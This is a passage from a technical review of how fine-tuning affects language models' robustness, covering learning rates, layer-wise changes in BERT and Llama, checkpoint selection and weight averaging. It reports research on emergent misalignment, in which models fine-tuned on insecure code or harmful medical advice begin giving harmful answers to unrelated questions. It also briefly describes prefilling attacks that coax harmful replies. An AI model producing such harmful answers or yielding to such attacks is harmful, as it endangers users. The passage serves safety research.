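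At equal training loss, models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Their internal vectors had also moved further from the original model's. Rofin and colleagues measured this by finding the main directions in which a layer's vectors vary, before and after fine-tuning, and averaging the angles between the two sets. An average of zero means the two sets span the same space. The measure compares representations, so two models with very different weights could still score zero.

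Most of the difference between learning rates appeared early in training. For the first 100 steps, the team recalculated the loss and the angle at points along each update. The angle grew in proportion to the size of the step, but the loss fell by less and less. For example, a small step might turn the representation by 0.01 radians and lower the loss by 0.03, while a step twice as large turns it by 0.02 radians and lowers the loss by 0.04. Lowering the loss by 0.12 would then take four small steps, which turn the representation by 0.04 radians in total, or three large steps, which turn it by 0.06.

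The results support one part of the distortion account, that models lose more shifted accuracy when their features move further. They also add a cause, a high learning rate, which the proof excludes by assuming infinitely small steps. In Kumar and colleagues' network, even a very low learning rate would distort the features, and a higher one would presumably distort them more.

Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest learning rate that doesn't hurt in-distribution performance. They report only the training loss for the instruction data, so they can't say how small that rate is. When Ren and colleagues used too low a rate, their mathematics models stayed in the early dip.

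### The learning rate during pre-training

The same team offers an explanation for catastrophic overtraining. The learning rate is usually reduced gradually at the end of pre-training, and this seems to move the model to a sharper region of the loss landscape, where a small change to the weights has a large effect on the loss. A model that starts fine-tuning from a sharper region forgets more at the same learning rate.

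Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for large models, so Rofin and colleagues added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. For two of their five models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate was constant for most of pre-training and fell only near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting and the movement of the representations after fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

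On this view, OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune not only because it was trained on more text, but also because its learning rate had fallen. The small models of Springer and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because they all finished at a learning rate of zero and longer training still made them more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the reduction may have contributed there too. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A direct test would continue pre-training one model on the same text with and without the reduction, then fine-tune both versions.

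### Neighbouring pre-training checkpoints

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and found changes much more abrupt than a slow increase in fragility.

In one test, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer breaks the pattern. If the last answer was 3 and the next problem is 68 − 60, a model that continues the pattern answers 4, while one that does the arithmetic answers 8. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout pre-training.

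Generalisation after fine-tuning also failed at some checkpoints and recovered at later ones. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, then asked which city it was. In another, they fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure computer code, which made some more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely.

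They then used their prompting tests to pick two checkpoints, a promising one at 4.5 trillion tokens and an unpromising one at 4.9 trillion. After identical fine-tuning on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA's science questions and the second 29.8%. They also tested prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to continue. After general instruction training, the first checkpoint resisted 53% of these attacks and the second 21%. The team also fine-tuned other checkpoints from around the same period, and the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint was still the best.

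Feature distortion doesn't explain this unless the quality of the pre-trained features itself jumps up and down. That is possible, since the theory takes this quality as given and ordinary benchmarks may not measure it, but the explanation would then depend entirely on changes in quality that the theory doesn't explain. A steady rise in sharpness doesn't produce a collapse followed by a full recovery either.

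Ordinary training noise also seems an unlikely cause. A single further training step barely changed the model's behaviour on these tests, even at a large learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues propose that general methods and shallow patterns compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent pre-training data determines which prevails. In a small follow-up, they continued pre-training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either arithmetic or pattern-copying in the test with sums. Each kind of data steadied the model towards the behaviour it was chosen to favour, while randomly chosen data left the model swinging.

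These swings also make it risky to compare only two checkpoints. The difference between OLMo-1B at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens could partly reflect which checkpoints happened to be good. The controlled runs with small models make it unlikely that the whole trend is accidental. But those runs measured how well the models predict text, whereas Wen and colleagues saw the largest swings on tests where a tempting shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

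## Which layers change, and which settle first

In most explanations, accuracy on shifted data falls because the model's features change, but fine-tuning doesn't change every layer equally. BERT's smaller version has 12 layers between the text and the classification head, and each computes new vectors from those of the layer below. Researchers often describe the lower layers, those nearest the text, as stable during fine-tuning. This can mean that they end up close to their pre-trained state, or that they reach their final state before the upper layers do. There is good evidence for the first claim in BERT, with at least one exception. The best-known evidence for the second comes from image networks trained from scratch. None of the main layer studies tests whether either kind of stability identifies the best checkpoint for shifted data.

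### Similarity to the start and similarity to the end

Both claims require a way to score how alike a layer is at two checkpoints. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced a popular one, short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. They run the same inputs through both checkpoints, record the layer's vectors, and keep the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each set. Next they find the combination of directions in one set that correlates most strongly with some combination in the other, then the next best pair, and so on. The score is the mean correlation over all m pairs:

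ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

Three pairs with correlations of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.8. A score of 1 means that a linear formula can convert either set of vectors into the other, so SVCCA does not detect some real changes. If fine-tuning rotated all of a layer's vectors in the same way, the score would still be 1, although the next layer would receive different numbers.

To find out how far a layer has moved, researchers have to compare it with the pre-trained checkpoint. To find out when it settled, they have to compare it with the last one. In this invented run, the lower layer moves little but settles late:

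| Point in training | Lower layer: similarity to start | Lower layer: similarity to end | Upper layer: similarity to start | Upper layer: similarity to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Halfway | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Three quarters | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| End | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The upper layer changes a lot, mostly in the first quarter of the run, when its similarity to its final state rises from 0.50 to 0.90, or 80% of the way to 1. Over the same period, the lower layer's similarity rises from 0.92 to 0.93, about 13% of the way. Half of the lower layer's change comes in the last quarter.

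Similarity to the final checkpoint can be misleading by itself, because a layer that barely changes will look settled from the first step. The lower layer starts at 0.92 and reaches only 0.93 after one quarter of fine-tuning, yet it still scores higher than the upper layer, which is at 0.90. A layer's starting similarity to the final checkpoint always equals its final similarity to the starting checkpoint, since both compare the same two checkpoints. A fairer measure of how settled a layer is would be the share of its own total change it has completed.

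### How far BERT's layers move

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and on dependency parsing, the task of identifying the grammatical links between words in a sentence. They compared every layer with its pre-trained version using representational similarity analysis, which scores how similar each pair of tokens is within each model and then correlates the two models' scores.

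On Wikipedia sentences, the layers nearest the input hardly changed for any task. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 to its pre-trained version. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Dependency parsing changed more of the layers, with clear differences from layers 4 and 5 upwards.

Freezing layers gave similar results. On MNLI, accuracy fell significantly only when the frozen part of the network reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, it fell when three or fewer layers could change, and on dependency parsing it fell with even fewer layers frozen. But lower layers can learn a task without the upper ones. When Merchant and colleagues removed BERT's upper layers and fine-tuned the rest, somewhere between three and six layers were enough to come close to the full model's accuracy on MNLI.

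Fine-tuning also preserved most linguistic information. Merchant and colleagues trained small neural networks to extract it from the vectors, and F1 never fell by more than 3 points on any of eight tests. Waldis and colleagues found much larger losses, but their linear classifiers may have missed information that a small network can extract.

The upper layers' vectors changed much less on Wikipedia sentences than on examples like the fine-tuning data, which agrees with the feature-distortion theory. However, SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, so for the model fine-tuned on SQuAD, the two kinds of input differ mainly in whether they include a question. A smaller change also doesn't show that the model does well on other text. The model could have kept its general abilities there, or it could have failed to carry over what it learned for the task. Merchant and colleagues compared only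 vectors in this test, not accuracy.

In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) compared the attention weights of the 24-layer version of BERT before and after fine-tuning on inference, sentiment and paraphrase tasks. These weights, which determine how much each word's vector draws on the other words, changed little in the lower and middle layers and drastically in the last ones. The layers' output vectors also changed more towards the top, as measured by SVCCA.

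The second result makes the upper layers appear to change more than they do, since a layer's output depends on every layer below it. To isolate each layer's contribution, Hao and colleagues restored the pre-trained weights of one layer at a time and measured the effect on the last layer's output. Restoring any one of the lowest 11 layers had little effect.

Those layers could still matter as a group, which a test of single layers could miss. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of separately trained image networks. Averaging any one layer didn't hurt performance, but averaging a large enough group did, and the middle layers caused most of the drop.

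Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT twice on each dataset with different seeds. The two copies had similar lower layers, but their upper layers diverged. On MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, attention began to diverge at around layer 9. The upper layers are therefore a plausible source of the large differences between seeds on shifted tests, although this experiment used only in-distribution data.

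### When the layers settle

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* by Zhou and Srikumar (2021) comes closest of these BERT studies to a trajectory, because it follows the layers from update to update. For each layer, they group the vectors by label, such as all nouns or all verbs, and measure the distance between every pair of groups. They correlate these distances with those in the pre-trained model. On four tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, the correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the upper layers.

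In the lower layers, the groups moved slightly and in almost the same direction, so the distances between them changed little. In the upper layers, they moved further and away from each other. This makes the labels easier to separate, but the effect on other tasks depends on which distinctions those tasks require. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tags pulled together words that have to be distinguished in a preposition test, and accuracy on that test fell from 87.8% to 83.2%. Fine-tuning on a related preposition task instead raised it to 88.5%.

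Zhou and Srikumar always compare a layer with its pre-trained state, so their curves can't show when the layer settles. If its similarity to that state levels off at 0.6, the layer may have stopped changing, or it may still be changing while staying about equally far from that state.

The idea that lower layers settle first comes largely from Raghu and colleagues, who compared each layer during training with its final state. They trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights. Layers near the input approached their final state before most later layers did, though the very top layers were an exception. They then froze layers from the bottom up during training. In a ten-layer network, for example, the first layer would stop changing after a tenth of the run and the second after two tenths. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, so the lower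 layers evidently didn't need the later training.

A pre-trained language model's lower layers are already useful when fine-tuning begins and often end up almost where they started, so their similarity to the final checkpoint is high from the start. The BERT studies by Merchant, Hao, Zhou and their colleagues don't report what fraction of each layer's total change has happened by each point in fine-tuning.

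There is some evidence that the network as a whole settles early. In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MRPC for five epochs and then for another twenty. The weights ended near where they were after five epochs, and validation accuracy was about the same. This doesn't rule out important late changes in accuracy on shifted data, such as the slow rise on HANS that Tu and colleagues found.

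Lower layers may also stop changing because too little of the error signal reaches them. Training calculates the gradient for a lower layer by passing this signal down through the layers above it, and the signal can shrink at each one. It also shrinks everywhere as the loss gets smaller. Adilova and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether lower layers stop early for this reason or because they have reached a good state. Another explanation is that the loss landscape is smoother for those layers, which lets them converge faster. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) cites a 2023 study for this view and contrasts it with the vanishing-gradient explanation.

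Merchant and colleagues accept vanishing gradients as a possible first explanation for BERT, but their dependency-parsing result suggests that other factors are involved, because the same network changed from layers 4 and 5 upwards on that task. The parser also had a different kind of head and trained for 20 epochs, so the task alone may not account for the difference. Small gradients also don't necessarily produce small steps under Adam, which both of Hao and colleagues' studies used, because it scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A direct test would be to raise the learning rate for only the lower layers after they had stopped changing. If the loss then fell further, those layers hadn't converged.

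### Undoing the changes after fine-tuning

A small change to a layer could still be important. In their 2019 study, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned the 24-layer BERT, then returned one third of its layers at a time to their pre-trained weights. They kept the fine-tuned head and did no further training. These are the validation accuracies:

| Dataset | Fully fine-tuned | Lower third reset | Middle third reset | Upper third reset |
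|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 86.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| RTE (inference) | 75.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 59.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 |

Resetting the lower third of the layers lowered scores by at most 2.2 points, while resetting the upper third reduced MNLI accuracy to the level of random guessing among three labels. Consistent with this, the loss landscape had a wide valley along the lower layers' direction of change and rose steeply along the upper layers' direction. On MRPC, though, the middle layers mattered almost as much as the upper ones.

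This test puts the upper third at a disadvantage because its output goes directly to the head, which was trained on the fine-tuned vectors and doesn't work with the old ones. This mismatch probably causes some of the collapse, so the test may exaggerate how much of the task the upper layers learned.

All four validation sets were also in-distribution, so changes to the lower layers could have almost no effect on accuracy there and still help or harm it on shifted data. If resetting these layers to their pre-trained weights raised accuracy on shifted data, that would suggest that fine-tuning had damaged them.

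### Restoring weight directions in Llama and Qwen

Jin and colleagues reported such a result for the Llama and Qwen models they had fine-tuned on the card game. Their method splits each weight matrix W into three parts:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the matrix's input, the columns of U are the matching directions in its output, and Σ contains the strength of each match. Fine-tuning changed the strengths by at most about 0.005, and restoring the old strengths barely affected accuracy. The team therefore restored the old directions and kept the new strengths.

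In the 2025 version of the study, the old directions came from the pre-trained model. According to the summary, restoring the first 25% of layers "recovers 70 to 80% of a model's OOD performance". Restoring the middle layers lowered in-distribution accuracy the most. Jin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning stores task knowledge mainly in the middle layers, while the lower and upper layers maintain more general abilities.

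It isn't clear what the 70% to 80% is a percentage of. If it is the model's peak shifted accuracy, the result is no improvement for Qwen, which still had 87% of its peak at the end of fine-tuning. If it is the accuracy lost since the peak, Qwen was getting only 6 fewer of the 234 hands right than at its peak, and recovering four or five of them could easily be chance. Llama is a better test because its accuracy had fallen by about half.

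The 2026 revision of *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* by Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), from the same study, doesn't repeat this figure in its main text. It takes the old directions from the checkpoint with the best shifted accuracy instead of from the pre-trained model. Restoring the first 10 layers and the last 5 recovered shifted accuracy in Llama, but restoring layers in Qwen made little difference to shifted accuracy. In-distribution accuracy fell significantly once the restoration covered the first 30 layers of Llama or the first 15 of Qwen.

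The revised experiment restores the first 5 layers, then the first 10, and so on through the whole network. Once every layer is restored, the model is almost the same as the best checkpoint, because the strengths hardly differ between checkpoints. Its shifted accuracy should therefore return to about its peak whichever layers matter, so the recovery after restoring the last 5 layers is weak evidence about those layers in particular. The recovery after restoring the first 10 is stronger evidence, because most of the network still had its late directions.

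That recovery suggests that changes in the lower layers can harm shifted accuracy, but it doesn't show that the changes were small. The 2025 version describes similar rotations throughout the network. In one matrix of the lowest layer, the strongest directions had turned by 25 to 30 degrees and the weakest by nearly 90. The revision gives much smaller angles, with less than 1 degree for the top 384 directions and about 14 degrees for the top 512. The two sets of figures may come from different matrices or methods. Large angles among the weak directions may reflect only a tiny change in the matrix, which can turn directions a long way when their strengths are nearly equal.

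In a more practical test in the revision, Jin and colleagues blocked updates along the strongest directions during fine-tuning. Shifted accuracy averaged 8.5% over checkpoints 800 to 1,200, compared with 5.7% under ordinary fine-tuning, and in-distribution accuracy was slightly higher too. The protected model still lost about half of its early shifted accuracy, and it did worse than the ordinary model at one of the five late checkpoints. Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary. It protects directions within selected matrices across the network, so it doesn't test whether the lower layers need more protection than the others.

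### Where good and bad BERTs differ

The upper layers seem more important for the word-overlap shortcut. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) reexamined the 100 BERT runs that had similar MNLI scores but very different HANS scores. They compared the ten runs that did best on the word-order pairs with the ten that did worst.

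In one method, stitching, they took the lower layers of one model, attached the upper layers of another without further training, and tested the combination on MNLI. If the join was low in the network, accuracy barely fell, whichever models they combined. When more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model, combining a good model with a bad one lowered accuracy significantly, but combining two good models or two bad ones still barely lowered it. Centred kernel alignment, another similarity score, separated the good models from the bad ones at about the same depth.

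So the good and bad runs apparently had interchangeable lower layers and differed mainly in the last quarter of the network. This fits the evidence that the upper layers change most and vary most between seeds, but it contrasts with the Llama result, in which restoring lower layers helped. The difference could come from the model, the task or the type of comparison. Brown and colleagues compared separate finished runs, while Jin and colleagues compared two points in the same run.

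Brown and colleagues detected the difference using only MNLI examples, but they had first sorted the models into groups by HANS score, and they didn't try to recover the groups automatically. To judge a single new run without shifted data, a developer would need to compare it with at least one model already known to be good.

### Holding the lower layers back

Gradual unfreezing controls when each layer can start to change. Training begins with only the top block of layers, then adds the next block down after a fixed number of steps until every block is training. *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu and Gurevych, 2024) tested whether this helps on shifted data and how many steps to wait before adding each block.

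Most of their experiments used images, including corrupted photographs and pictures in new styles. The text experiments used XLM-R, fine-tuned in English on SQuAD or MNLI and tested in other languages. They trained it with LoRA, so unfreezing a block meant starting to train its added weights, not the pre-trained ones. The scores are averages over four runs:

| Test | English, standard | English, gradual | Other languages, standard | Other languages, gradual |
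|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD (question answering, F1) | 83.0 | 83.8 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| MLQA (question answering, F1) | not reported | not reported | 56.3 | 58.5 |
| XNLI (inference, accuracy) | 83.2 | 83.4 | 71.8 | 72.5 |

On XQuAD, the gap between English and the other languages narrowed from 14.2 points to 13.1 because the other languages improved more. The gain on XNLI was only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs.

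Liu and Gurevych suspect that gradual unfreezing works in a similar way to training the head first. The upper layers can learn the basics of the task before the lower layers start adapting to the upper layers' errors. Raghu and colleagues used the reverse order, letting the lower layers change early and then freezing them. Both can work, because the method of Raghu and colleagues concerns networks that start from random weights, while gradual unfreezing mostly concerns networks whose lower layers are already useful. The text results suggest that a pre-trained encoder doesn't need early changes in its lower layers.

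To choose the interval, the team measured sharpness and Fisher information, which is how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to small changes in the weights. They summarised Fisher information as

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(ŷ | x)‖²

where x is a training input, ŷ is an answer drawn from the model's own predictions, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Both measures changed rapidly at first and then more slowly. Unfreezing seemed to work best soon after they began to stabilise. In the text experiments, an interval chosen from Fisher information in this way beat 80% of randomly chosen ones. That is a fairly easy comparison, because the possible intervals include long ones that harm accuracy in every language.

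Neither measure reliably predicted shifted accuracy. In networks trained from scratch, gradual unfreezing increased sharpness early in training but still improved results on corrupted images. Liu and Gurevych therefore use the measures to decide when to unfreeze layers, which is a different task from choosing a finished checkpoint.

### Can layer stability pick a checkpoint?

A rule that uses layer similarity to choose a checkpoint in the middle of a run would need a threshold, such as stopping when the top layer's similarity to its pre-trained state falls below 0.8. Without a threshold, choosing the checkpoint most similar to the pre-trained state would always select the model before fine-tuning, which hasn't learned the task. Choosing the one most similar to the final state would always select the last checkpoint.

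A single threshold probably won't work for every task, model and test set. Fine-tuning on dependency parsing changed much more of BERT than fine-tuning on MNLI did, and restoring layers affected Llama's shifted accuracy but hardly affected Qwen's. Accuracy on HANS and PAWS can also peak at different checkpoints in the same run, so a single stability score can't select the best checkpoint for both.

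Li and Murray's rule chooses checkpoints for cross-lingual text generation by comparing the vectors for two languages at the same checkpoint. It shows that comparing vectors can sometimes help, but it doesn't measure whether a layer has stopped changing. To test whether layer stability is a useful guide, researchers would have to record each layer's similarity to its starting state and the model's shifted accuracy throughout many runs, set a similarity threshold on one kind of shift, and try it on another. They would also have to compare this threshold with stopping after a fixed number of steps, because similarity to the start tends to fall as training continues and may reflect little more than how long the model has trained.

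## Choosing when to stop

Suppose a developer has five checkpoints from one fine-tuning run and has to keep one of them. The developer can measure loss and accuracy on in-distribution (ID) validation data, but not accuracy on the shifted data that the model will face in use. In this invented example, shifted accuracy could follow either of two curves:

| Checkpoint | ID validation loss | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy, curve A | Shifted accuracy, curve B |
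|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 80 | 70 | 66 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 86 | 73 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 88 | 71 | 67 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 89 | 66 | 72 |

The developer might keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the one with the highest ID accuracy, or simply the last one. Compared with the best checkpoint for the shifted data, these choices lose the following number of points:

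| Rule | Checkpoint | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Highest ID accuracy | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Last checkpoint | 5 | 7 | 0 |

No rule that uses only ID data can suit both curves. The ID numbers are the same for both, so any such rule picks the same checkpoint, and each of the five checkpoints is at least 5 points below the best on at least one curve. If the two curves were equally likely, each of the three rules would lose 3.5 points on average.

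Both curves are plausible, since shifted accuracy peaked early in the card game and dipped and then recovered in the eight-epoch mathematics runs. To do better than guess when to stop, a developer needs some evidence about which pattern is more likely for their task.

### The last checkpoint is hard to beat on familiar data

Choosing a checkpoint is difficult even when the validation and test data come from the same source. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied this easier case in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using 75 runs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly trained on small sets of mathematics problems. Each run had 10 to 31 checkpoints. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the worst, so choosing well seemed to offer some gain.

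The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss scored an average of 0.76 points below the last one (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32 points). Chang and colleagues also tried two rules based on the checkpoints' answers to the validation questions. One keeps the checkpoint with the most correct answers. The other, which doesn't need labels, finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that gives these answers most often.

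Across a slightly larger set of 81 runs, the first rule beat validation loss by 0.74 points and the second beat it by 0.90. Compared with always keeping the last checkpoint, the differences were −0.01 and +0.14 points, and both confidence intervals include zero. Comparing either rule only with validation loss would therefore make it look effective, even though it may do no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

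One reason is that the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chang and colleagues split each test set in half, chose the best checkpoint on one half and tested it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other. Increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 raised test accuracy by only roughly 0.3 points for both answer-based rules. The team then trained 12 new models on commonsense questions and used up to 1,024 questions for validation. The two rules again beat choosing by validation loss, by about a point, but showed no clear gain over using the last checkpoint.

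All of these experiments tested ID selection, so they don't show that the last checkpoint is a good choice for shifted data. On curve A, the last checkpoint is the worst of the five. The averages also combine setups with different results. In the mathematics experiments with the full validation set, choosing by correct answers helped in 9 of 19 combinations of model and training method and hurt in 10. But the results do weaken the case for selecting by validation loss, which did worse than no selection even on ID data.

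### Success can rise while validation loss gets worse

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) found a case closer to curve B in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*. They trained agents (models that act in an environment over many steps) in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The training tasks, which they call easy, included cleaning an object and putting it away. The shifted test used three task types missing from the training data. They call these tasks hard, and examples include heating or cooling an object before putting it away.

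Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on recorded solutions to the easy tasks for up to 50 epochs, and checkpoints were tested along the way. Validation loss usually reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily, but success on the hard tasks often kept improving well past epoch 10. In several settings it was highest near the end of the run. The same thing happened in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science tasks. However, some late checkpoints did much worse than the ones just before and after them.

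Success on new examples of the easy tasks also kept rising as the loss got worse, so much of the mismatch is between loss and success, not between familiar and shifted data. The loss measures how much probability the model gives to the exact actions in a recorded solution, but an agent can complete a task with different actions. An overconfident model's few wrong actions also add a lot to the loss, even if the model gets more actions right than before.

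Choosing a checkpoint by its success on the easy tasks might have worked better than choosing by loss, but once that score nears 100%, it is almost useless for telling which later checkpoint is better at hard tasks. In the team's main experiments, fine-tuning raised the success rate of a Ministral model with 8 billion parameters from 8% to 98.6% on the easy tasks and from 0% to 34.4% on the hard ones.

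Ferraz and colleagues therefore ignore validation loss and train for a fixed 10 epochs on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld. They suggest training even longer when success on unseen tasks matters most. Their evidence for longer training comes from one base model, and the ALFWorld test has only 61 hard tasks, so a score of 34% has a standard error of about 6 points. Their finding does fit the late rise in HANS accuracy that Tu and colleagues saw in BERT.

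### Stopping before bad behaviour spreads

Developers usually want what a model learns to carry over to new inputs, but sometimes they want to prevent this. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A shifted test made up of such questions measures the rate of harmful answers, which should stay low.

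Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for checkpoints that had learned the narrow task but not the wider misbehaviour. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two seeds for nearly all, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. Each copy completed 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and another language model graded the completions from 0 to 10. A run counted as misaligned if the insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than the secure-code copy.

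Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three other models did so with one. For these seven runs, the table shows the latest checkpoint without significant misalignment and how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then:

| Model | Seed | Latest safe step (of 40) | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100% |
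| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, a developer could have avoided misalignment by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the task performance. Misalignment came later than task learning, but not always late in the run. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost mastered insecure coding by step 8 of 40, and its alignment score began falling sharply right after.

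The checkpoints labelled "safe" may be less safe than they appear, because a real difference can miss significance when there is too little data. At the end of training with the first seed, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse after insecure code than after secure code. This difference just missed significance (p = 0.051), so the run counted as aligned, while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a difference of 1.02. Searching backwards from the end for the first non-significant result also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance.

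Early stopping may have only hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B. When Schreiber and Goldstein added instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained copy's 52% to 53% and far above the secure-code copy's 21% to 27%. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. Under an "evil" instruction, its early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained copy and 36% for the secure-code copy.

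Training on reckless medical advice gave a very different result. All 12 models became misaligned, and one had no safe checkpoint. For the other 11, the latest safe checkpoint came within the first four steps, when the model had completed between 4% and 72% of its total fall in training loss. The average was 39%, compared with 93% for insecure code. The insecure code figures come from a direct test of the task, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

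Schreiber and Goldstein think the difference comes from the subject, because advice that endangers patients is close in meaning to the test's questions about harm and safety, and a model can hardly learn one without the other. Honesty on other subjects was easier to protect. Seven of the medical models got worse at TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and four of them had a safe checkpoint after at least 90% of the fall in loss. The paper reports this as four of six because it excludes a model with no safe checkpoint.

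Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give another reason not to count on a safe window for stopping. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and none produced clearly better alignment at the same or a lower loss. Financial advice may be another subject too close to the test questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so a stopping point that works for one dataset may fail for a slightly different one.

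Developers who can't get intermediate checkpoints can lower the learning rate instead. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with GPT-4o because they had access only to the finished model. Cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Averaging the first and last weights

A developer can also move the final model part of the way back to where it started. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, called this WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. The new weights are

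θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

where θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, θ₁ for the weights afterwards, and α for a number between 0 and 1. If one weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6 during fine-tuning, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.4. The method requires no further training, and the mixture is no slower to run than either model.

The original experiments were on images, mostly with CLIP, which can classify photographs without any fine-tuning. These are accuracies for the largest CLIP model in the study after fine-tuning on ImageNet:

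| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Mixture with α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Mixture with the best α for each column | 87.1% | 77.4% |

The equal mixture beat both of the models it averages on both measures. Choosing α with the help of the test labels added only half a point under shift, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default. Averaging also did better than taking a checkpoint from partway through fine-tuning. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Averaging made the choice of learning rate less important.

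The simplest case, in which fine-tuning changes only the last layer, shows how a mixture can beat both models. Averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the scores that the two models assign to each class. Suppose the initial model gives a sketch of a lemon a score of 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", while the fine-tuned model gives it 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the mixture correctly answers "lemon". The mixture follows the more confident model, and Wortsman and colleagues found that the initial model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

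This equivalence fails when all the layers change, because each layer works on the output of the one below. The mixture then works only if accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights, with no barrier like those between some BERT runs. The initial model also has to be able to do the task. An encoder with a new classification head can't do it, because the head's weights are random, and averaging would mix them with trained ones. A developer could presumably train the head alone first and use the resulting model as θ₀.

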